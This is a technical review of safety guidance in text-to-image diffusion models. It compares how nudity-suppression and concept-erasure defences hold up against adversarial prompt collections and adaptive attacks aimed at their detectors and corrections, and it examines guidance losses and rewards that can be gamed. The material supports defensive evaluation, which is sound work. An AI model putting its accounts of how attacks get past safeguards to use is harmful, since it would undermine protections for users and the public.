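A user who wants a nude picture from a protected service can try wordings that its suppression method doesn't catch. Researchers test for this with public collections of adversarial prompts, mainly Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of these prompts that still produce the forbidden content, as measured by a specified detector. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, some suppression methods reduce this rate from around 90% to a few percent, but the rate rises again when the prompts target the defence itself.

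### Energy-based steering and Dynamic Semantic Steering

Energy-based steering puts a separate vision model into the sampling loop. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, decode the clean estimate at each step and show it to a vision-language model, which they ask whether the image contains nudity or sexual content. The probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no" give a score, the energy, which the sampler tries to keep low:

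$$\ell = \log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" of 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and "yes" has 75% of the combined probability. Whenever this share exceeds 50%, the method adds fresh noise to the latent and moves it in the direction that lowers $\ell$. A second version uses CLIP, which compares the picture with 17 words for nudity and 100 everyday words such as "apple" and "bed". Generating a picture takes 6.7 seconds with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model, compared with 4.0 without protection.

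Dynamic Semantic Steering, which Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, introduced, corrects the prompt's embedding and the model's cross-attention features. In advance, a language model writes 256 descriptions of the unwanted concept, and the method looks for harmless captions with nearby meanings. During sampling, it compares the features $f$ from a layer in the middle of the U-Net with typical features for both groups. If $f$ is too close to the unwanted group, the method moves it from the unwanted average $C_S$ towards the harmless average $C_B$:

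$$f \leftarrow f + a\,(C_B - C_S), \qquad a = \frac{(f - C_B)\cdot(C_S - C_B)}{(1+\lambda)\,\lVert C_S - C_B\rVert^2}$$

A larger $\lambda$ weakens the correction. Suppose $C_S$ is (3, 0), $C_B$ is (1, 0), $f$ is (3, 2) and $\lambda$ is 0. Then $a$ is 1 and $f$ becomes (1, 2). The first number now matches the harmless captions' average, but the second hasn't changed. The correction only moves $f$ parallel to the line between the two averages, so it doesn't remove any trace of the concept perpendicular to that line.

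### Attack success rates

The table below shows attack success rates for nudity in percent, without and then with protection. NudeNet is a nudity detector, and a picture normally counts as a violation if its NudeNet score exceeds 0.6, though Tan and colleagues used 0.45 for UnlearnDiffAtk. Q16 is a classifier for inappropriate images in general. Kil and colleagues' region-by-region method is called example-based spatial guidance. They used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to separate full from partial violations, and the table includes only the full ones. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

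| Method | Base model | Checker | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed negative guidance | SD 1.4 | NudeNet | 85.4 → 33.8 | 91.6 → 19.7 | 65.5 → 18.3 | 94.9 → 45.3 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | SD 1.4 | NudeNet | 85.4 → 2.6 | 91.6 → 1.8 | 65.5 → 5.9 | 94.9 → 16.4 |
| Fixed negative guidance | SD 3 | NudeNet | 67.5 → 13.9 | not tested | 54.2 → 20.4 | 48.6 → 9.0 |
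| Concept Removal Guidance | SD 3 | NudeNet | 67.5 → 6.0 | not tested | 54.2 → 8.5 | 48.6 → 2.4 |
| Energy-based steering, CLIP | SD 1.4 | NudeNet | 93.4 → 10.5 | 74.7 → 10.1 | 67.6 → 21.8 | 95.2 → 15.5 |
| Energy-based steering, vision-language model | SD 1.4 | NudeNet | 93.4 → 11.2 | 74.7 → 1.3 | 67.6 → 7.8 | 95.2 → 11.5 |
| Energy-based steering, CLIP | SD 3 | NudeNet | 70.1 → 22.4 | 62.0 → 21.5 | 57.0 → 17.6 | 63.9 → 13.7 |
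| Example-based spatial guidance | SD 1.4 | Qwen3-VL, full violations | 74.2 → 2.6 | 50.6 → 2.5 | 33.1 → 1.4 | 63.8 → 15.4 |
| Dynamic Semantic Steering | SD 1.4 | Q16 | 13.0 (own prompts) | 97.0 → 2.5 | 19.5 (own prompts) | 93.6 → 3.5 |

"Own prompts" means that Gong and colleagues generated new prompts against their defence. They give no unprotected rate for those prompts. The first four rows come from Choi and colleagues, and their Ring-A-Bell figures here are averages over three versions of that collection.

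In the same study, Concept Removal Guidance clearly outperforms fixed negative guidance, even when both degrade benign pictures equally. When Choi and colleagues increased its strength until its CLIP score on benign prompts fell to 30.49, the same as for fixed guidance, 8.3% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 45.3% under fixed guidance. The lowest rates are based on few pictures, however. Kil and colleagues used a version of P4D with 151 prompts, so a rate of 2.6% is four pictures.

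Comparisons across studies are much less certain. On MMA-Diffusion, Kil and colleagues found 63.8% full violations for the unprotected model, while NudeNet found about 95% violations, so their 15.4% and Choi and colleagues' 16.4% don't measure the same thing. Results may not be comparable even when studies use the same checker. Three studies used NudeNet at 0.6 to test SAFREE, an older method that filters unsafe meaning out of the prompt's embedding, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 8.8% according to Tan and colleagues, 27.8% according to *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) and between 36.8% and 52.6% according to Choi and colleagues. Different versions of Ring-A-Bell probably account for much of the variation.

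On MMA-Diffusion, the same three studies report similar rates for SAFREE, from 59.0% to 61.1%, so their results can be compared cautiously. But changing the sampler alone moved Concept Removal Guidance from 16.4% to 9.9% and fixed guidance from 45.3% to 59.8%. The gap between Concept Removal Guidance and energy-based steering is no larger than the sampler's effect.

Results for Safe Latent Diffusion vary widely between studies. Against MMA-Diffusion, Choi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 88% or more for every version they tried, while Gong and colleagues measured 18.2% using the Q16 checker. The two studies found nearly the same rates without a defence, so the checker, the settings or both can evidently matter more than the choice of defence.

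### What the checkers miss

A suppression method can score well on safety by ruining the picture. In Kil and colleagues' test on Ring-A-Bell, RECE, which edits the model's weights, produced no full violations, but 45.6% of its pictures had no recognisable connection to the prompt. The figure was 3.8% for the unprotected model and 1.3% for example-based spatial guidance. RECE would look nearly perfect if pictures were only classified as safe or unsafe. Kil and colleagues report that NudeNet and Q16 often classify the noise from a collapsed generation as safe.

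A ruined picture satisfies "no nudity", but it is no more useful to the user than an output blocked by a filter. The usual quality scores miss this problem because studies such as those of Choi and colleagues and Tan and colleagues compute them on benign captions. They can still detect other damage. On Stable Diffusion 3, energy-based steering raised the FID from 29.0 to 56.3, which is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' description of the loss as slight.

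In their main score, Kil and colleagues count partial violations on the four-way rating as safe, but a service that forbids all nudity couldn't treat them that way. Qwen3-VL's ratings matched human ratings on 93.0% of the pictures tested for sexual content but only 70.0% of those tested for harassment.

Checkers can also miss a concept that is still there. After Choi and colleagues removed the actor Brad Pitt from SDXL, GPT-4o-mini recognised him in none of the pictures, but Qwen3-VL recognised him in 25%. Energy-based steering adds the risk that pictures score well on the model that guides the sampler but still show the concept. Tan and colleagues largely avoid this in their nudity test by using NudeNet as a separate checker. In their celebrity tests, though, one CLIP model guides the sampler and another checks the result, so both may miss the same things. They also saw unnatural fine texture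 in some steered pictures, which they suspect arises when the latent leaves its normal path.

### Concepts other than nudity

Most of these tests target nudity, which seems to be one of the easier concepts to suppress. Choi and colleagues tested violence with three versions of the Ring-A-Bell attack, using Q16 to detect violent images. Between 96% and 99% of the prompts succeeded without protection, 63% to 76% with fixed negative guidance, and 25% to 30% with Concept Removal Guidance. Dynamic Semantic Steering had trouble with violence even on ordinary prompts. It left no sexual content that Q16 could detect, but 35.5% of its images for violent prompts were still violent.

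Kil and colleagues found a similar spread on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, using 60 prompts for each of seven categories. With example-based spatial guidance, 98.3% of the pictures for sexual prompts were safe, compared with 58.3% for self-harm and 46.7% for illegal acts. Illegal acts and harassment depend on what people in the picture are doing to one another, which is probably harder to capture in a direction or a mask than bare skin is. Metaphorical prompts avoid the explicit words that a list of unwanted phrases would match. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method raised the share of safe pictures for these prompts from 26.0% to 51.0%.

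Suppressing one concept gives little protection against another. With Concept Removal Guidance set to nudity, 87% to 91% of the adversarial prompts for violence still worked. A low attack success rate for nudity therefore doesn't show that a model's images are safe in general.

### One signal for several decisions

According to *Decoupled Safety Control*, many methods fail because they use a single description of the unwanted concept to define what to avoid, detect it in the emerging picture, determine the correction and set how long the correction lasts. If the word "nudity" only partly matches a picture of a half-dressed dancer, for example, the method may underestimate the nudity, start late and correct too weakly. Since the same word also determines the direction of the correction, the method may change the dancer's pose while leaving the bare skin.

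In Concept Removal Guidance, the direction $d$ towards the unwanted concept determines the presence score and the direction and strength of the correction. Choi and colleagues' tests show that the method's success depends on the words used to define $d$. They chose their seven terms using unsafe pictures generated from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, two of the collections they later used for testing. When they replaced these terms with eight from the language model Grok, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion. On UnlearnDiffAtk, which they had not used to choose the original terms, it fell from 5.9% to 4.9%.

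*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a separate decision process to an existing method. For each possible correction, it calculates three numbers from the current step:

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(g, d^-)\big), \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(h, d^+)\big), \qquad \eta = \max\big(0, \cos(g, h)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the direction of the correction and $h$ is the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt. The vectors $d^-$ and $d^+$ are the current evidence for unsafe and benign content. The method rejects a correction if $\kappa$ is too low, $\eta$ is too high, or the correction would act on too small an area. Of the remaining corrections, it chooses the one with the highest $\pi$.

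Suppose a strong correction has $\pi = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, while a gentler one has $\pi = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.1$. If the limit for $\eta$ is 0.3 and both pass the other tests, the method selects the gentler one, because the strong one would interfere too much with benign content. Separate factors then set its strength and duration. When no correction qualifies, only the original safeguard applies. This protects benign content but leaves the most entangled cases to that weaker safeguard.

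On MMA-Diffusion, the addition reduced the attack success rate, measured with NudeNet, from 88.1% to 16.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60.1% to 16.7% for SAFREE. It added only 0.16 seconds per picture to SAFREE, though the CLIP score on benign captions fell from 30.98 to 30.36.

The researchers also reset one stage at a time to SAFREE's default. Resetting only the timing raised the rate from 16.7% to 49.2%, and resetting even the least important stage raised it to 39.4%. So resetting any one of the five stages undid more than half of the improvement. This fits the diagnosis that the stages depend on one another. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment removes parts of the new method rather than tracing a detection error through an old one.

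### Prompts aimed at the defence

A fixed collection shows whether a defence stops prompts written before it existed, but an attacker can keep trying new prompts against the defence in use. Gong and colleagues tested both situations with NSFW-200, a set of 200 explicit prompts. They ran the original prompts, then used SneakyPrompt to search for new versions against each defence separately. The table shows attack success rates in percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with Q16 as the checker.

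| Defence | Original prompts | Prompts aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| ESD (retrained weights) | 13.8 | 51.5 |
| SafeGuider (changes the prompt's embedding) | 3.5 | 36.3 |
| MACE (retrained weights) | 6.3 | 19.8 |
| Dynamic Semantic Steering | 2.8 | 17.5 |

SafeGuider does better than MACE on the original prompts but worse on the targeted ones. The targeted prompts made each of these five defences at least three times as likely to fail, and the four others in the study also did worse. For methods tested only on fixed collections of prompts, a failure rate of 2% or 3% may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would resist a determined attacker.

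Gong and colleagues went further in testing Dynamic Semantic Steering, giving the attacker its detection score, its threshold and its method for computing corrections. The attacker could submit any number of prompts but couldn't change the software. Without the defence, 93.5% to 100% of the resulting prompts produced the target concept. The rates with the defence are below, in percent, with the share that escaped detection in brackets.

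| Concept | Attack on detection | Attack on correction | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 17.5 (10.0) | 25.5 (2.0) | 23.0 (7.0) |
| Weapons | 30.0 (17.5) | 43.5 (3.5) | 38.5 (12.5) |
| Van Gogh's style | 13.5 (12.0) | 18.0 (2.0) | 25.5 (11.0) |

When the attack targeted correction, the method nearly always detected the concept but often failed to remove it, as in the earlier example, where the correction left the second number unchanged. The attack on detection shows that a detector can score well in ordinary tests and still miss adversarial prompts. The detector had an AUC of 0.997 on a sample where prompts and pictures did not match on the concept, yet up to 17.5% of the adversarial prompts got past it.

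When Gong and colleagues replaced the harmless captions with one generic safe destination, attacks on correction succeeded 83.2% of the time on average, compared with 29.0% for the full method. Methods that use a fixed steering vector, such as CASteer, might have a similar weakness, but this experiment didn't include them.

Gong and colleagues point out that their defence still blocks most of these prompts. That is a fair reply, and few competing defences have faced a comparable test. But the measured attack success rates are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve. For two of the three concepts, the attack on both parts was weaker than the attack on correction alone, although it could have used the same prompts, so the search evidently missed the best ones. An attacker who finds a working prompt can also reuse and share it, which an average over prompts doesn't capture.

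### Avoiding a concept and removing it

If a model had lost the ability to draw nude figures, no prompt could make it draw one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish this loss of ability from avoidance, in which the model keeps the ability but avoids drawing the concept. They tested seven methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as a church and a parachute, and three art styles.

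Their probes try to recover the erased concept in different ways. Textual inversion searches for an input vector that produces it, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt that does. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. Another probe adds extra noise at every step so that generation can take other paths, and keeps the result closest to the concept. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts in pictures meant to show them.

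| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
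| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient Ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. The probes show that UCE and the two versions of ESD mostly teach the model to avoid the concept, while Gradient Ascent comes closest to removing it. The methods that resisted the probes best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

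Lu and colleagues also tracked how the pictures changed as the erasure became stronger. Gradient Ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute for the erased concept, while ESD produced varied pictures, like those from a model given no clear instruction. The two categories overlap, however. RECE did well against UnlearnDiffAtk but poorly against textual inversion. Task Vector resisted both, yet it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting.

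Guidance during sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so it steers the model away from a concept without removing it. Lu and colleagues didn't test such methods, but they note that people with sufficient access to a model's parameters can get around them. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the guidance out. A service can prevent its users from doing that, but it then depends on the method to detect and correct the concept in every picture.

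The completion probe also illustrates the risk of starting the correction late, though the comparison is imperfect because active guidance pushes away from the concept, while an edited model only continues from its input. A service that lets users start from their own half-noised picture gives them a similar way around the suppression.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes defenses that change the model's weights by repeatedly searching for inputs that revive a concept and training the model against them. A more thorough search makes the model more robust but takes more computation. The paper's own method, which needs four minutes per concept, is meant to ease this trade-off. Changing the weights isn't always safer than using guidance. In Choi and colleagues' nudity test, MACE, which changes the weights, let through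 15.9% of the P4D prompts, compared with 2.6% for Concept Removal Guidance, but did slightly better on MMA-Diffusion, at 12.7% against 16.4%.

Choi and colleagues present their method as one layer of protection alongside others, as does *Decoupled Safety Control*. A second layer, such as a filter on finished pictures, helps most if it fails on different prompts from the first. Attack success rates measured separately for each method don't show whether it does, so a service would have to test attacks on the layers together to find out.

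## When the guidance loss is low and the picture is wrong

Suppose a user asks for two cats in one box, and the model draws three there, with all the attention for "cat" inside the box. The backward-guidance loss is zero despite the extra cat, because it depends only on the share of attention outside the box and not on the number of cats. A loss that measures the right property on ordinary pictures can also fail, because steering can lead the model to unusual pictures on which the loss is inaccurate.

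### Counting with attention maps

Drawing a separate box for each cat doesn't solve the problem, because both boxes share one word and therefore one attention map. *Training-Free Layout-to-Image Generation with Marginal Attention Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the prompt "Five eagles are flying in the sky". An earlier method kept the attention within three of the boxes, but the attention in those boxes together represented one eagle instead of three. Endo also acknowledges that his loss can't distinguish several masks that belong to the same word, so it can't guarantee the number of objects.

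The method of Chen, Li and colleagues, called MAC, first multiplies each cross-attention map by the self-attention map. This spreads a word's attention to similar-looking parts of the picture, such as the edges of the object. MAC then combines three losses. The first penalises attention outside the boxes, much as backward guidance does. For a word with several boxes, the other two are:

$$L_{\text{outline}} = \frac{\text{attention on the boxes' outlines}}{\text{total length of the outlines}}, \qquad L_{\text{share}} = \Big(1 - \min_k \frac{\text{attention in box } k}{\text{total attention}}\Big)^2$$

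Suppose two boxes of 10 by 10 locations are side by side, and one cat lies across both. The 20 outline locations where the boxes meet have an attention value of 0.8, and the other outline locations have a value of 0. The outline loss is 20 × 0.8 / 80 = 0.2, and separating the attention into two patches lowers this loss. But the model can also lower it by leaving one box empty, which Chen, Li and colleagues observed when they used only the first two losses. The share loss discourages this because it is 0.81 when one box holds 90% of the attention and the other 10%, but only 0.25 when each holds half.

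For each combination, a separate object detector, Grounding DINO, counted the objects in pictures generated from 3,000 counting prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, which falls when the picture has extra objects, and recall, which falls when objects are missing.

| Losses used | SDXL | GLIGEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Attention outside the boxes | 76.7 | 79.9 |
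| Adding the outline loss | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| All three | 80.4 | 83.3 |

On SDXL, the first loss alone did not improve the object count, although it raised the accuracy of object sizes from 20.0% to 30.3%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the complete method reached an F1 of 77.9, compared with 73.2 for backward guidance and 58.3 without guidance. Its precision was 89.5% and its recall 68.9%, so missing objects were still more common than extra ones.

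The share loss formula doesn't require exactly one object per box, although Chen, Li and colleagues write that it ensures this. If the left box contains two cats, the right box contains one, and each box holds half the attention, all three losses can be at their minimum. The share loss's minimum also depends on the number of boxes. With five it is 0.64, so a total that is low for five eagles would be high for two. MAC stops updating the latent once the total falls below a set threshold, so a misleadingly low loss can end the correction too soon.

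Cao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-T2I* that earlier work on attention losses focused on overlap between the attention of different subjects and neglected attention scattered within a single subject. They add one loss that gathers each subject's attention and another that pushes the attention of different subjects apart.

### Low loss from an ordinary classifier

A classifier might seem a safer guide than an attention map, since its job is to recognise what a picture shows. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, analysed guidance by classifiers trained only on clean images. At each step, the method computes the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$, gives it to the classifier $f$, and changes the noisy image $x_t$ to reduce the loss for the wanted class $y$:

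$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \eta\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(\hat{x}_0),\, y\big)$$

In one experiment, Shen and colleagues used the classifier ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and computed the loss on 100 real photographs of that class for comparison. During guidance, the loss fluctuated in the early steps and then fell quickly, both in a run that succeeded and in one that failed. Low loss and failure can therefore occur together, but they show only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how often this happens.

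Shen and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the loss keeps falling once the changes between steps become small. This is why guidance works, but it also makes a low final loss less informative, because the optimisation will tend to produce one whether or not the picture contains an indigo bird.

The failed run reflects a well-known weakness of classifiers. A tiny, carefully chosen change to many pixels can completely change a classifier's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. The gradient of the loss can point towards such a change, and following it then lowers the loss without drawing the bird. To show this, Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps without a diffusion model. The steps produced no recognisable object with ResNet-50, but with a classifier trained on noisy images they produced pictures that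 resembled the target, a cock or a goldfinch.

### Why training on noise helps

The smoothing proposition of Shen and colleagues explains the difference. Take any loss $\ell$ whose absolute value never exceeds $C$, even one that jumps abruptly. Now average it over Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$:

$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x + \sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad |\hat\ell(x) - \hat\ell(x')| \le \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

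A function with such a limit on its rate of change is called Lipschitz, and the factor in front of the distance is its Lipschitz constant. With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the constant is 1.6, so changing the image by a distance of 0.05 can change the averaged loss by at most 0.08. Without the noise, the same change could move the loss across its whole range.

A classifier trained on noisy images must classify images consistently despite random variation in their pixels. Noise hides the faint patterns that fool an ordinary classifier, so lowering the loss takes a larger change to the image, which is more likely to involve the shape and colours of a real bird.

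This protection weakens as sampling proceeds, because the bound grows as the noise shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the constant is 80. The proposition also only limits how fast the loss can change, so it doesn't guarantee that following the gradient leads to the right object. A second bound limits how fast the gradient itself changes. Shen and colleagues state it as $2C/\sigma$, but the calculation in their proof gives $2C/\sigma^2$.

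The first remedy imitates this averaging for an ordinary classifier. At every step, it makes ten altered copies of the clean estimate by shifting, resizing, recolouring or partly covering it, and averages their gradients. This reduces the influence of patterns that fool the classifier in only one exact position. The ten copies raise the time per step only from 0.54 to 0.57 seconds, because the classifier is much smaller than the diffusion model.

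The second remedy is an adaptive step size, which becomes larger when the gradient is small:

$$\text{change to the image} = -\eta\,\frac{\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. In one example, a model that tended to draw faces turned to the right had to draw them turned to the left. An earlier method, FreeDoM, failed to do this in 50 steps, but the adaptive step size succeeded.

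Shen and colleagues added both remedies to FreeDoM and tested the result on 1,000 faces for each type of guidance. The average distance from the requested sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4, and the FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3. The FID is more convincing because the guidance doesn't optimise it. On ImageNet, they guided the model with one version of CLIP and scored the pictures with a larger one, so that pictures wouldn't score well just by exploiting weaknesses in the first. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7, but the two versions may share weaknesses. None of the methods tested could follow prompts with positions such as "below". Shen and colleagues conclude that only additional training could remove misleading gradients completely.

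### Does this apply to attention losses?

Shen and colleagues analyse external networks, mainly classifiers. They leave attention-based guidance for future work because it depends on representations that emerge during training and are hard to analyse, so applying their explanation to attention losses is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that attention maps come from the denoiser, which learned from noisy images, so they may already have some of the smoothness that ResNet-50 lacks. One reason to accept it is that training never required the map for "dog" to indicate whether a dog is present, whereas a classifier at least learns from labelled examples.

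The closest direct test available is Endo's experiment with guidance strength, in which an outside segmentation model scored the layout:

| Guidance strength | Mean IoU (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.329 | 23.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.427 | 23.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.457 | 24.9 |
| 0.16 | 0.442 | 27.6 |

Stronger guidance on the attention maps improves the layout considerably at first, which would not happen if the loss were meaningless. The layout then gets worse at the highest strength, as Chen, Laina and Vedaldi also saw with backward guidance. This resembles over-optimisation, but Endo gives no loss values, so the loss may have stopped improving too. A better test would record each picture's final loss and a detector's result, then compare guided and unguided pictures with the same loss. If the guided ones failed more often, steering would have made the loss less reliable.

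Some evidence suggests that attention maps, before anyone optimises them, do indicate whether the model has depicted what was asked. *TextGuider* (2025), a paper on rendering text in images, compares FLUX's maps for text that appeared with its maps for text the model left out. When the text appeared, the quotation mark's token was active over the whole text area, and each text token was active over its own part. When the model omitted text, important tokens often had weak signals or attention went to irrelevant areas. The method then guides the latent towards the successful pattern, which makes that pattern weaker evidence that the text has appeared.

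### High rewards for the wrong picture

The same problem, called reward hacking, arises when a method raises a score, or reward, instead of lowering a loss. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which repeatedly adjusts the sampling noise to increase a reward. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was a model's rating of visual appeal, DNO produced a highly rated picture without a fly. When the reward was darkness, it produced nearly black pictures without the white cat the prompt asked for. When the reward was a small file size, the picture became almost blank.

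DNO tries to prevent such results by keeping the adjusted noise statistically ordinary. Zhai and colleagues show that closeness in noise isn't enough, since a tiny change to the starting noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, instead penalises departures from what the model would have drawn with the original noise $z_0$:

$$L = -r(x_0) + \beta\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\lVert s(x_t \mid z_0)\rVert^2 - \lVert s(x_t \mid z)\rVert^2\big)$$

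Here $r$ is the reward, $z$ the adjusted noise, and $s$ the model's score, a vector proportional to its noise prediction. The sum replaces a measure of how much the two distributions of pictures differ, because that measure would be too hard to compute. A larger $\beta$ keeps the pictures closer to the original distribution but allows less improvement in the reward.

Since MIRA optimises this penalty, a low penalty is weak evidence. Zhai and colleagues therefore used a separate measure, CMMD, to compare the results with 900 ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. DNO's pictures had a distance of 0.281 and MIRA's 0.063. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, even though the reward model rated MIRA's lower on average. On SDXL, the share was only 55.8%. Given the same running time, MIRA won only 53% of comparisons against generating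 50 pictures and keeping the one with the best appeal rating.

Staying close to the original distribution prevents some failures, but it can't correct a model that usually omits an object. If most of the model's pictures for a prompt lack the fork, a picture without it is typical of that distribution.

### Overshooting without a flawed reward

One might blame reward hacking on flaws in the models that compute the rewards. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove that common guidance methods can overshoot even with a very simple reward. The ideal method would draw pictures from

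$$\tilde p(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

This distribution favours pictures that have a high reward $r$ and are likely under the original model, $p$. The strength $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Sampling from it exactly requires the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the finished pictures that could emerge from the current noisy state. In practice, methods estimate this average from a few possible pictures, often just one.

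Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the resulting error for a Gaussian distribution and the reward $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$, which is highest at the target value $a$. Suppose a property of the pictures has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let $q = \lambda v$. Under the noise schedule they analyse, the results are:

| | Share of the distance from $\mu$ to $a$ that the mean moves | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
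| Ideal distribution | $2q/(1+2q)$ | $v/(1+2q)$ |
| One-sample guidance | $\sqrt{\pi q}\;e^{-q}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt q)$ | $v\,e^{-2q}$ |

The function erfi is the imaginary error function, a relative of the error function used for the normal distribution. With $\mu = 0$, $v = 1$, $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the ideal distribution has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.33. One-sample guidance gives a mean of 3.23, beyond the target of 3, and a variance of 0.14. Its average reward is −0.19, compared with −1.33 for the ideal distribution. Judged by reward alone, the guided pictures look much better, even though they move too far and vary too little.

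Extra samples help slowly. The proof shows that the distribution with $k$ samples differs from the one-sample distribution by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. Doubling the bound that applies to 8 samples would take 4,096. A cheaper remedy is to weaken the guidance while the finished picture is still uncertain, using

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the variance of the pictures that could still emerge at step $t$. This is exactly right for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For real images, users have to tune the assumed variance. In examples with FLUX.1, ordinary guidance towards blue erased an artist or the candles from the scene, and the weakened guidance kept them. When the reward was brightness in one corner and darkness elsewhere, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture. These are selected examples,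 but they show a simple reward displacing the content of the prompt.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also describe a failure that weaker guidance can't fix. Suppose half of a model's pictures contain a dog, and the reward is 0 with a dog and a fixed negative number without. The reward is constant within each group, so its gradient is zero there and can't steer the sampler. Guidance based on any finite number of samples still produces a dog only half the time. Generating $n$ pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a dog with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 99.6% for eight pictures.

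Real scores aren't perfectly flat, but a test with FLUX.1 showed a similar pattern. The reward was the log-odds that a vision-language model would answer "yes" when asked whether a neon sign read "ECLIPSE", the same kind of score that energy-based steering uses for nudity. Guidance tended to raise the score without fixing the picture, while choosing among several pictures improved the result substantially. To control whether an object is present, generating several pictures and choosing one may therefore work better than steering a single picture harder.

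### Steering with one score and selecting with another

These results support the general rule that the more strongly a method optimises a score, the weaker a good score is as evidence about the picture. Choosing the best of several guided pictures by the same score weakens that evidence further, because it may select the picture whose score is most misleading.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, tested the precaution of selecting pictures with a different classifier from the one used for guidance. They guided an ImageNet model towards a class with one classifier, selected among the candidates with either the same classifier or a second one, and used a third to judge the selected pictures.

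| Candidates | Correct class, same classifier for both | Correct class, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

With separate classifiers, four candidates gave better results than eight with a single classifier. The averages cover only two classes, so the size of the gain may differ for other classes. Both classifiers were vision transformers that differed in input resolution, and less similar ones might have caught more errors. Even in the best case, about half the selected pictures were wrong.

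A score loses much less of its value when it is used only to select pictures, not to steer them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used FLUX.1 to generate about 96 pictures per prompt to choose from. A separate language model graded the results out of 100.

| Score used to select | Visual appeal | CLIP score | Separate grade |
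|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Visual appeal | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.1 |
| Combined ranking by all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.2 |

Selecting pictures for appeal slightly reduced their agreement with the prompt, and vice versa, but the separate grade rose in every case. Ma and colleagues explain that each candidate is still an ordinary output of the model. Selection can exploit a scoring error only if one of the candidates triggers it, while gradient steering can create a picture that does.

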